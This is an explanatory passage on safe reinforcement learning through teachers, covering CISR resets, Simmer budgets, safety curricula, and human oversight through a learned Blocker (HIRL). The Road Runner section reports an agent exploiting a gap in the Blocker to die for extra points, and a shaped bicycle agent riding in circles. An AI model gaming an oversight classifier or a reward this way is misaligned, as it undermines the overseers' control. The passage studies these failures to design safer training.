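The hard reset has the opposite problem. It sends the student back to the start, just as a real fall would, so the student has no reason to rely on it, but a beginner rarely gets far enough to find the goal. An unsupervised student also starts again when it falls, but it still learns the task because there are fewer holes than trigger states. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away, and a student that moves at random has a 15 percent chance per move of falling into a hole and a 30 percent chance of entering a trigger state. It makes 20 moves without being sent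 back about once in 26 attempts if it has no teacher, and about once in 1,250 attempts with the hard reset.

The optimised curriculum policy starts with a soft reset, under which the student finds the goal, and later switches to the hard reset. The hard reset sends the student back to the start, which forces it to give up its risky shortcuts. This no longer prevents it from learning, because it already knows where the goal is. The student therefore does better than it would under either type of reset alone.

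The bandit curriculum in the table comes from a method in OpenAI's *Teacher–student curriculum learning* (2017). Its teacher gives a student more practice on whichever task the student is improving at fastest, and returns to tasks the student is getting worse at. Since this teacher learns nothing from one student to the next, it has to try all the interventions on each new student. According to Turchetta and colleagues, this slows training. The trials include time under the hard reset, from which a beginner learns very little.

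### Does the teacher need to learn at all?

One reviewer doubted that a search was necessary, arguing that with only one or two switches, a simple heuristic such as switching at regular intervals might do as well. Turchetta and colleagues responded with evidence that the teacher improves across students. The reviewer accepted this but replied that the evidence didn't show whether a large share of the possible curricula would have worked well too.

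In *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, Sextro and Loos later found two simple rules that outperformed the learned curriculum policy in their own version of the experiment. On the original map, the learned policy achieved 74.3 percent success, less than the 82.0 percent for the one-tile soft reset alone. Always moving the student back six steps achieved 92.1 percent, and moving the student back progressively further during training achieved 88.6 percent. On a larger map, the learned policy achieved 87.9 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for the soft reset and 92.9 percent for moving the student back eight steps.

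These simple rules also needed some tuning. Sextro and Loos tried nine distances for the fixed rule and kept the best one for each map, so the comparison somewhat favours that rule. Without a teacher, their students had 64.1 percent success on the original map, which is worse than those of Turchetta and colleagues and suggests that the two versions also differ in other ways.

Even so, the fixed rule's result is informative because it involves no curriculum. A reset of six steps is large enough to discourage carelessness but still leaves the student with part of its progress. The CISR teacher could only send students back one step or all the way to the start, and it learned to combine these two extremes when a single intermediate reset might have been enough. In this task, a better set of interventions seems to help at least as much as a better order.

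However, a larger set of interventions would make the search harder. Three interventions and two switches give 27 possible sequences, before the teacher has set any thresholds. Ten interventions would give 1,000. Turchetta and colleagues expect that richer curriculum policies will need a measure of how similar two interventions are, so that the result for one can help predict the result for another. The number of steps back would be one such measure, but it is less obvious how to compare different kinds of intervention, such as training wheels and knee guards.

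### Lunar Lander

The second experiment, the Moon landing, has continuous states and is closer to a real control problem. The ground around the flat landing pad is rugged and changes between episodes, and the student cannot sense its height above the ground, so it can be sure of landing safely only on the pad.

The teacher could use either the narrow funnel or a wide one, which differ only in width. In both cases, it stops a spacecraft that leaves the funnel and puts it back inside. Directly above the pad, the teacher steps in when the spacecraft tilts too much or moves too fast vertically for its height. The map extends one unit to either side of the centre, and the pad extends 0.2 units. The narrow funnel is almost a vertical shaft. At a height of 0.4 units, it extends only 0.02 units beyond each edge of the pad, while the wide funnel already covers the whole map.

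The teacher could switch once. Averaged over three repetitions, the results differ slightly from those of the main experiment given earlier:

| Teaching rule | Success after training | Crashed or left the map | Failures per student in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum policy | 89.2% | 9.9% | 1.7 |
| Wide funnel only | 79.2% | 19.1% | 3.5 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.7% | 23.8% | 0.9 |
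| No teacher | 88.5% | 9.2% | 1,251 |

The optimised curriculum policy starts with the narrow funnel and then changes to the wide one. The narrow funnel makes exploration easier because it keeps a beginner above the pad, where it has many chances to find out how to land. In the wide funnel, a beginner spends more time drifting elsewhere. One reviewer found it strange that the narrow funnel should help exploration, since it keeps the student out of most of the map. The wide funnel is useful later, when the student has to practise reaching the pad from further away. Under the interventions, beginners finished episodes so rarely that Turchetta and colleagues had to add a time limit of 500 steps, with a penalty of 100 points for exceeding it.

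Students with the optimised curriculum landed about as reliably as those without a teacher, but failed about 740 times less often during training. This is the best evidence that CISR makes training safer. The evidence that the search matters is weaker, because two interventions and one switch allow only four sequences, and two of those keep the same funnel throughout.

### Other kinds of student

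Learning a curriculum policy takes many students, so the policy is more useful if it also works for other kinds of students. Turchetta and colleagues tested this in the Lunar Lander task. Some students had noisy position sensors, typically off by 2.5 percent of the landing pad's width. Others had a smaller neural network, with one hidden layer instead of two. In both cases the teacher used the curriculum policy it had learned with the original students.

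With noisy sensors, students trained under the teacher landed successfully 83.4 percent of the time after an average of 2.6 training failures, compared with 86.0 percent after 1,696 failures without a teacher. With the smaller network, students had a 92.1 percent success rate after 1.9 failures with the teacher, and 94.5 percent after 1,175 failures without one. The reduction in training failures therefore transferred almost completely to these students, but their success rates were two to three percentage points lower than without a teacher.

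The students with noisy sensors also had a third more training time and could receive larger penalties for breaking the constraints. Turchetta and colleagues made these changes by hand because the task was harder, so the test doesn't show that the whole training set-up transfers without adjustment. They suggest training the teacher in simulation before using it with physical robots. That would solve the cost problem, but the thresholds would have to suit a robot whose returns and rescue rates may be quite different from those in the simulator.

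### What it costs to train the teacher

Both tables show only the failures of students trained after the teacher had finished learning. On the frozen lake, the teacher tried 10 random curriculum policies and then 20 proposed by GP-UCB, training one student with each. In Lunar Lander, results varied so much between students that each trial used the average score of ten. The teacher tried the four possible sequences and then ten further proposals, which took 140 students in total.

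Each Lunar Lander student trained for 1.5 million steps, so the teacher needed 210 million steps in all. On a machine that acts 50 times a second, this would take about 49 days of continuous operation, compared with a little over eight hours for one student. On the frozen lake, the total was 3.3 million steps.

Two reviewers raised this issue. One pointed out that the results of Turchetta and colleagues leave out the first 30 to 100 learners, and the other wanted them to discuss whether it is ethically acceptable in a real setting for the earliest students to fare worse than later ones. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) also object to needing several students, and propose a curriculum that adapts to a single student without pre-training.

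We can estimate how many training failures the Lunar Lander results leave out. If the 140 students failed as often as the students in the table who had a teacher, between 0.9 and 3.5 times each, they failed about 130 to 490 times in total, well below the 1,251 failures of one student without a teacher. Training the teacher would therefore prevent more failures than it causes, even if only one student ever benefits from it.

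### One failure in ten landings

The students are much less safe without the teacher. After training under the optimised curriculum policy, they crashed or left the map in 9.9 percent of their Lunar Lander episodes. At that rate, a student fails as often in its first 17 episodes without the teacher as it did in 1.5 million steps of training.

The teacher is probably not the main cause of these failures, since students without a teacher failed at nearly the same rate, 9.2 percent. With the smaller network, the rate was about 5 percent under the same curriculum policy, so the failure rate depends a lot on the student's own design. Proposition 1 doesn't rule out these failures, since a student can run out of training time before it finds a policy within the tolerances.

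Turchetta and colleagues assume that the teacher cannot stay with the student after training, because its interventions may depend on equipment that exists only in the laboratory. They argue that any safety mechanism practical enough to use in deployment is likely to be part of the agent already. CISR therefore makes training safe for a student that will later work alone, but it doesn't provide a way to decide when the student is good enough to be deployed.

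### Scoring students without protection

To learn, the teacher also has to score finished students, which may be unsafe. CISR's theory therefore includes a special intervention $i_0$ that meets the conditions of Proposition 2, and the teacher scores every student under its protection. The score $\hat V(\pi)$ is the student's return in this protected environment. If the student breaks a constraint there, the teacher instead receives a reward of $-2TR_{\max}$, where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in the environment. The scores tend to be too low because the protected environment has more constraints than the real one, but the teacher can find out that a student is unsafe without the student having to fail.

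Turchetta and colleagues did not use this in their experiments. They protected students with the current intervention during training, but scored trained students in the original environment, reasoning that training was over. They did the same with students from the early rounds, whose curricula may have been very poor. On the frozen lake, a student trained entirely under the hard reset would have gone out onto the ice without knowing how to reach the goal.

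Neither table includes the failures from this scoring in its training failures. The training failure column counts only failures under the teacher's supervision, and the failure rates after training come from ten new students per teaching rule. The zero for the frozen lake is therefore correct for the supervised training of those ten students, but it does not mean that no student fell through the ice while the teacher was learning its curriculum policy.

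The number of uncounted failures could be large. In the final Lunar Lander test, Turchetta and colleagues ran students for 200,000 steps without protection. A trained student needs between 150 and 250 steps to land, so the test included about 1,000 landing attempts, of which about 100 failed at the rate in the table. If each of the 14 groups went through a test of the same length, the scoring caused at least about 1,400 failures, more than a student without a teacher has in all of its training. Training the teacher would then reduce the total number of failures only if the teacher went on to teach at least two students.

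None of this matters in a simulator. On real machines, the protected evaluation would avoid most of these failures, but it could make the search harder. In Lunar Lander, with a landing reward of 100 and episodes of 500 steps, the penalty for breaking a constraint would be 100,000 points. A good student earns about 236 per episode, so one broken constraint would outweigh more than 400 good landings, and the scores would depend almost entirely on which students broke one. A smaller penalty for each rescue would make the scores more informative for GP-UCB.

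## Teachers that choose training tasks and safety budgets

A CISR teacher needs a set of working resets and many trial students before it can teach well. Several later methods need neither; their teachers work with one student and adjust its tasks or cost limit as it learns. Toonen and Simão, for example, let the student gather knowledge in safe environments before it has to use that knowledge in more dangerous ones.

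Teachers of this kind are easier to set up, but they cannot intervene when a student is about to do something unsafe. They also learn about danger only from costs the student has already incurred. A CISR teacher can get similar information without damage by counting how often it rescues the student.

### Simmer: a budget that grows

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) introduced Simmer, in which the teacher controls only the cost limit. The student treats this limit as a budget for the episode and always sees how much of it is left. If we ignore discounting, the remaining budget $z$ starts at the limit $d$ and shrinks with every cost:

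$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t,a_t).$$

Simmer adds $z$ to the student's state, so the policy can depend on it. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and two routes to a goal cross inside a hazardous area. The first route costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, and the second costs 2 before and 8 after. Either route uses the whole budget, but a student that arrives by the first and leaves by the second incurs a total cost of 16. If the state contains only the student's position, it is the same at the crossing whichever route the student arrived by. Adding $z$ lets the student distinguish a remaining budget of 2 from one of 8.

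In Simmer, the teacher starts with a safety budget below the real limit and raises it between stages of training. Its developers had noticed that students with small budgets cause smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. They suspect that students quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe, and that a small budget makes them learn this before doing much damage.

A fixed timetable for raising the budget would ignore how the student is doing. One version, PI Simmer, therefore corrects the timetable with a proportional-integral controller, a standard tool in control engineering. Let $d_k$ be the budget in stage $k$, $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ the reference value from the timetable and $c_k$ the cost that the teacher measures. The basic update is

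$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - c_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{j \le k} e_j,\; -\delta,\; \delta\Big).$$

The first term responds to the latest error $e_k$ and the second to the errors of recent stages added together. The clip function keeps each change between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For example, with a reference value of 20, $K_p = 0.5$, $K_i = 0.1$ and $\delta = 2$, four stages might go as follows:

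| Stage | Budget | Measured cost | Error | Sum of errors | Change before clipping | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 14 | 6 | 6 | +3.6 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 18 | 2 | 8 | +1.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27 | −7 | 1 | −3.4 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 19 | 1 | 2 | +0.7 | 17.5 |

In the third stage the student incurs a cost of 27, far over its budget, and the teacher responds by lowering the budget for the fourth. The controller makes another breach less likely but cannot prevent the first, because it lowers the budget only after the student has incurred the cost.

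A second version, Q Simmer, has a list of budgets and learns when to move up or down the list. After a stage with excessive cost, the teacher earns 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for keeping or raising it. After a very safe stage, raising the budget earns the most. In a task where the student had to swing up a pendulum while avoiding a forbidden range of angles, both versions kept violations low after an initial burst. PI Simmer did better, but its developers had to give it a timetable for changing the budget.

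### How much safer Simmer makes training

Simmer's developers tested the two controllers only on simple tasks. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, they instead used a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They compared this with the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, which had a budget of 25 throughout. With the rising budget, cost per step over all of training was 22 to 30 percent lower in six tasks. At the end of training, both methods had costs close to 25 in most of the tasks. The rising budget reduced the return from 27.5 to 24.0 in one driving task and increased it slightly in two others.

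The cost fell by about as much as we would expect from the stricter budgets. In the task where a simple robot has to reach a goal, the cost was 1.77 per 100 steps with the rising budget and 2.51 without it. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so these are 17.7 and 25.1 per episode, and the average of the four budgets is 17.5. The students seem to have incurred roughly the cost that the teacher allowed at each stage, so the teacher can reduce the total cost of training by allowing less. This works only if the student can still solve the task on a small budget, as Simmer assumes. The student also needs more practice, because it in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

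The Simmer paper compares the method with CISR. It recommends Simmer for a new task about which the designer knows little, because Simmer adjusts the safety budget during the student's own training and needs no trial students. It recommends CISR when a teacher can transfer what it has learned from another task. Simmer lets an episode continue after a violation, and the paper suggests adding resets like those in CISR. The initial burst of violations seems unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment, according to the paper, so Simmer reduces failures but does not eliminate them.

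### Low-cost tasks before high-reward tasks

Simmer changes the limit and keeps the task fixed. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which keeps the limit fixed and chooses a new set of tasks for the student after each round of practice. In one example, the student starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and has to reach goals along the top, with a hazardous area in between. The teacher decides where to put each practice goal and how close the student has to get to it.

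An older curriculum method, CURROT, starts with easy goals and moves them towards the final ones as long as the student earns enough reward. In this maze, it moves the goals straight into the hazardous area. Goals there are close to the start, so the expected return is high, but the student can reach them only by incurring costs. The student then either learns to cross the hazard or stays out and fails the task.

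SCG adds a condition on cost. If $\varphi$ is the distribution of final tasks, the teacher looks for a practice distribution $\varrho$ that solves

$$\min_{\varrho}\; W(\varrho,\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r(x) \ge \zeta \;\text{ and }\; V_c(x) \le \tilde D \;\text{ for every task } x \text{ in } \varrho.$$

Here $W$ measures how far the practice tasks are from the final ones, and $V_r(x)$ and $V_c(x)$ are the student's expected return and cost on task $x$. A further condition keeps the new tasks close to ones that the student has recently managed. Since a beginner may not meet both thresholds on any task, SCG works towards them in three phases:

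1. The teacher looks for low-cost tasks. It keeps a list of successful tasks, adds any new one whose cost is no higher than the list's median, and chooses further practice tasks near those on the list. If the median is 4, a task that cost the student 3 goes on the list and one that cost 7 does not. The phase ends when the median is down to $\tilde D$.
2. The teacher does the same with return, until the median return reaches $\zeta$.
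3. The teacher requires both low cost and high return, and moves the tasks towards the final ones.

In the maze, this moves the goals up the right-hand side, around the hazard. The teacher needs the student's costs and returns on each task, but not a model of the dynamics.

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods (CURROT, SPDL, PLR, GoalGAN and ALP-GMM), none of which takes cost into account. They also tested three baselines: training on the final tasks from the start, CURROT with a condition on cost instead of return, and CURROT with the cost subtracted from the return. All nine methods used the same Lagrangian learning algorithm and a cost limit of zero. Each method had ten training runs in the maze and five in each of two other tasks, driving a simulated car to a goal and pushing a box to a goal.

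SCG was the only method that learned an optimal policy in all three tasks, meaning zero cost and the highest success rate in the median run. CURROT and the version with subtracted costs did so only in the maze, and the other six methods did so in none of the tasks. To measure safety during training, Koprulu and colleagues added up the amounts by which the student's expected cost exceeded the limit. In the maze, SCG had a lower total than CURROT and the version with subtracted costs, although all three ended with zero cost and 100 percent success.

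The restriction to successful methods matters because, in the maze, the student that trained on the final tasks from the start had the lowest excess cost of all but did not reliably learn to reach the goal. Koprulu and colleagues think such students may have become too cautious.

They also tested SCG without some of its phases in the box-pushing task. A student that started at the third phase had the highest excess cost of all the variants. When they left out just the first phase, the excess cost was only slightly higher than with full SCG, but several runs ended with an unsafe policy.

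SCG does not guarantee a limit on the excess cost a student will incur. If the first tasks are unsafe, SCG may need several rounds to find safe ones, and the student incurs cost during the search. Its teacher can move the goal but not the student, so once the student is heading for a hazard, the teacher cannot intervene until the next task.

### Limits that start loose

Unlike Simmer, which starts with a strict limit and relaxes it, *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) starts with a loose limit and tightens it. Its student receives a reward only if it completes the task and its total cost for the episode is within the limit. The limit starts loose because a beginner would almost never succeed under a strict one, and so would have almost no rewards to learn from.

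Their teacher looks at the student's recent attempts at a task and finds the cost limits under which at least half of them would have succeeded. It then chooses the one closest to the final limit. Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. The cost of an answer is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the final limit is 20 tokens. Three answers are wrong, and the five correct ones have 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 tokens. The teacher sets the limit at 90, because four of the eight attempts would then have earned a reward. Once the model writes shorter answers, the limit drops. If fewer than half of the answers are correct, regardless of length, the teacher accepts a lower success rate.

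Tzannetos and colleagues prove that tightening the limit gradually can greatly speed up learning in a simple environment. The student makes $H$ left-or-right choices in a row, and only one sequence of choices meets the final limit. A student that chooses at random needs $2^H$ attempts on average to find it. If the limit tightens gradually, the student can learn the choices one at a time, and the number of attempts grows only in proportion to $H^3$. If we set the error probability in their formula to 5 percent, the student needs about 2,750 attempts for 12 choices, compared with 4,096 under the final limit. For 20 choices, it needs about 12,400, compared with more than a million.

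They also used the method to shorten the reasoning of language models, which often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Tzannetos and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on simple word problems and ran it on a laptop:

| Training | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77% | 138 | 7.5 |
| No limit on length | 91% | 121 | 8.1 |
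| Final limit from the start | 61% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Gradually tightened limit | 74% | 3 | 0.6 |

Introducing the limit gradually gave much better results than imposing the final limit from the start, and the model was about twelve times as fast as before. But training without a limit raised accuracy to 91 percent, 17 percentage points higher than with the gradual limit and its shorter answers.

The teacher's signal is the student's success rate. The method does nothing to keep training safe, and early on it rewards behaviour that would break the final limit. This is harmless when the limit is on the length of an answer. In another experiment, the limit was on the number of steps that a simulated agent took on lava, and a real robot could not safely learn that way.

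### Practising the dangerous cases

A student that trains in a simulator can fail without doing damage, so its teacher can seek out danger instead of avoiding it. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* with four-legged robots made by their employer, ANYbotics. The robots already walked well but still had occasional accidents, such as hitting a lower leg against a step. These are too rare for a teacher to get a reliable count for every combination of terrain, speed and disturbance.

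The teacher therefore trains a second neural network, a *safety critic*, to predict the future safety cost from any state. The cost covers leaning too far, folding the legs too close to the body, and contact with the thighs or lower legs. The critic predicts a range of possible costs, and the teacher averages the worst 6 percent or so. It then gives the student more practice on the terrain where this average is highest, and repeats disturbances that occurred in risky episodes. It still chooses 30 percent of the terrain settings at random so that the student also practices in other conditions. The student's reward stays the same.

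The tenth of states with the highest predicted risk had nearly seven times the average rate of collisions within the next two seconds. In simulated tests weighted towards difficult terrain, students whose teacher used these predictions failed in 4.8 percent of episodes, compared with 6.2 percent under a curriculum that favours tasks on which the student is improving. The evidence that the predictions are better than recent accident records is weaker. When the teacher used such records instead, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, but the difference varied widely between training runs.

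Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the trained policies on real robots, without the critic. The robots hit a lower leg in 10.7% of crossings of a 25-centimetre step, compared with 29.0% under the curriculum based on improvement. However, their feet scuffed the step about twice as often. The safety cost did not include foot contact, so the teacher did not target situations that caused it. On a staircase, the robots hit a lower leg in none of 50 trials, compared with 33 of 50 under the standard curriculum.

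These gains are in safety at deployment. During training, the teacher exposes the student to risky conditions by design, which is acceptable only because the falls are simulated.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) also direct practice towards doubtful cases and calculate bounds on how often the finished student will break its safety constraints. After ordinary training, they run the student 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses the states so that similar ones lie close together. The teacher then draws two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one strict and one lenient, and treats the states between them as *tentatively unsafe*. It finds starting states that led to these and lets the student continue training from there.

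With 99.9 percent confidence, Prashant and Easwaran report the following bounds on the probability of a violation:

| Stage of training | Ant | Cart with pole |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| After more ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| After practice on tentatively unsafe states | 9–18% | 10–15% |

The lowest upper bounds among the other curriculum methods tested were 24 percent for Ant and 19 percent for the cart. The practice therefore made the students safer and left less doubt about how safe they were. An upper bound of 15 percent still allows about one violation in seven runs.

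The guarantee covers the trained policy, not failures during training. It also assumes that every starting state is safe and that the student will face the same kinds of situations in use as in the 1,000 test runs. A cart that passes the test on a smooth track could fail far more often on a rough one without contradicting the bound.

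## A human who blocks actions and lowers the reward

A person watching a student can stop it from doing something dangerous, which a teacher that only chooses tasks or budgets cannot do. People can also often recognise danger without being able to define it in advance. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses these abilities in a scheme called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), in which the person overrides dangerous actions and lowers the student's reward for attempting them. Nobody can watch a student for a hundred million steps, so a classifier learns to imitate the person's decisions and eventually takes over.

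### From a person to a classifier

At each step, the person sees the state $s$ and the action $a$ that the student proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the student receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of its reward. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive is allowed to go too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

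CISR's designer has to define the trigger states before training starts, while the person in HIRL reveals them one decision at a time. The program stores each pair of state and action with a label for whether the person blocked it, and a neural network called the *Blocker* learns to predict the labels. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, so the threshold starts very low and rises only until the student can learn the task. Once the Blocker does well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently takes over from the person.

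The person must recognise a catastrophe just before it happens, know an action that averts it, and react in time, but does not have to know the student's learning algorithm or be good at the task. The need to react in time rules out fast tasks that nobody can slow down. Saunders and colleagues also restricted their experiments to *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which a last-moment change of course can prevent. Losing a point in the video game Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. In the experiments on points of no return, the loss of the cube that slid off the table was not locally avoidable either.

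### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games, treating certain harmless events as catastrophes. Two of the researchers slowed the games down and oversaw every frame for the first 4.5 hours. The Blocker then supervised the student for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
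| Space Invaders | The student shoots its own barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The student dies on Level 1 | 1 in 200 frames | 1 in 10,000 frames |

When the Blocker overrode an action in Pong, it moved the paddle up instead. In Space Invaders it let the student make the same move without firing, and in Road Runner the student had to choose again. The overrides did not seem to make the games harder to learn. Students under HIRL improved faster and scored higher than students that received only the penalty.

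The Pong Blocker also worked for students it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues tested it on students with different network designs or a different learning algorithm, and on one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the students still mastered the game. A designer could therefore train a Blocker once and use it for many students, at least when the catastrophe is this easy to recognise.

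### The penalty without the block

Saunders and colleagues tested whether blocking was necessary by training other students that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward a student could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These students caused far fewer catastrophes than students without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the games.

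In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned because its recent training data no longer cover it. A student that avoids the forbidden zone stops experiencing the penalty for entering it. Its estimate of how bad the zone is can then drift until it tries the zone again. After one student mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

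Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation by counting how often a student under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe. It did so about once in 80 episodes while it was still learning, and about once in 330 after they stopped its learning. When they also made it always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. A student that keeps learning after its teacher has left would therefore sometimes enter the zone. HIRL avoids this by never removing the Blocker, so it offers training safety and safety under permanent supervision, but not deployment safety in the sense of CISR.

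### Where the classifier fell short

Road Runner was harder because students could die in more varied ways and could sometimes score more by dying. A student that died at the right moment repeated part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, until the student happened on a way of dying that looked different from anything in the Blocker's training data. The Blocker did not block it, the student earned more points, and the death rate rose almost to that of a student without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths dropped by a factor of 20, to the rate in the table.

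A test on past decisions can miss such a weakness in the classifier because the student's behaviour changes as it learns. A student that explores widely and repeats whatever earns reward will also tend to return to the classifier errors that earn it reward, so the errors it finds are not a random sample. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight when the student's behaviour starts to change.

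### How labour grows when catastrophes are rare

The person has to watch until the Blocker has seen enough examples of catastrophic actions. If $t$ is the time the person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples required and $\rho$ the number of observations for each such example, the total time is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

For Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N_{\text{cat}}$ was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of watching. The ratio $\rho$ was this low only because a beginner often attempts catastrophes. After 200,000 frames, the student had learned to avoid them and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the student had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock.

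A fast learner can therefore take longer to supervise than a slow one. A similar problem arose in Space Invaders. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the student stayed to the left of it and hardly ever went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at those barriers, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

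Catastrophes can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, a student might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Saunders and colleagues conclude that HIRL as they built it would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

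Even 120 examples are few for a safety device. If a Blocker caught all 120 new catastrophic actions in a test, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be about 2.5 percent. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, it would have to catch every one of about 3,000 examples.

The classifier still saves a lot of work compared with having a human watch throughout. In a short conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and estimate that overseeing all 5 million frames would take 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, overseeing them all would take 500 hours, unless each label covers four frames, which would make sense if the student chooses an action only every fourth frame.

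The 2017 paper proposes several ways to reduce the labour. The student could seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, which lowers $\rho$. The person could explain what makes an action catastrophic, so that the classifier needs fewer examples. Or the person could take breaks while the student is in familiar situations, but the program that calls the person back must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

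### Later systems

HIRL's fixed replacement actions were a weak point, since "move up" is not a safe response to every danger. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related design by Hilleli and El-Yaniv. Their classifier also learns from a person to detect danger, but it then switches control to a backup policy trained on the person's demonstrations.

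*UniIntervene++* (2026) takes the automation further for robots that learn in the real world. A second agent, which learns alongside the student, decides when to intervene, which corrective action to take and when to give control back. In most earlier systems of this kind, a human operator did all three. A person still stands by to take over for safety, whereas in HIRL the person leaves once the classifier is good enough. *UniIntervene++* also describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The student learns to avoid situations that make the person step in, so the person's corrections don't have to be close to the best possible action.

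### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

HIRL combines an override with a penalty. If a teacher can only change the reward, it has to choose the change carefully, because some changes make no difference to what the student should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified these in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The teacher gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

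$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a whole run, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

The humanoid on its treadmill might have a potential of 0 when it stands upright and −5 when it leans. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses 4.95 points when it starts to lean and gains 5 when it straightens up, which are also worth 4.95 when discounted by one step. It gains the same 5 points if it falls and the episode ends there, because the end of an episode has a potential of zero. Giving the fallen state a potential of −50 does not help either, because a humanoid that stays in that state earns 0.5 points at every later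 step, and in the long run these points offset the loss exactly.

Such rewards can still speed up learning by giving the student earlier feedback on its progress, but they cannot make an optimal student give up a risk that raises its expected return. Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. To deter a student, the teacher therefore has to use another kind, which may also change behaviour the teacher wanted to keep. In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward on every approach and lost none on the way back.

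### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the student earns between 0 and 1 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The most it can ever earn is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. A risky stride makes it fall with a probability of 10 percent, which ends the episode, while a cautious step is completely safe. The teacher knows nothing else about the reward and has to allow for the worst case, in which the student earns 100 points if the stride succeeds and nothing if it plays safe. A penalty $C$ for falling deters the student only if

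$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times C < 0,$$

so the penalty has to be more than 900 points, or nine times as much as the student could earn in a perfect run. The required penalty grows quickly as falls become less likely:

| Chance that the stride ends in a fall | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |

A teacher who knows more about the reward can use a much smaller penalty. If the teacher knew that the cautious gait earns at least 80 points, the risky stride could gain the student at most 10 points on average before the penalty, so any penalty above 100 would be enough. If the cautious step is itself slightly dangerous, the penalty has to be larger, because the student risks it with either choice. With a 5 percent chance of falling after the cautious step, the teacher would need a penalty of more than 1,800.

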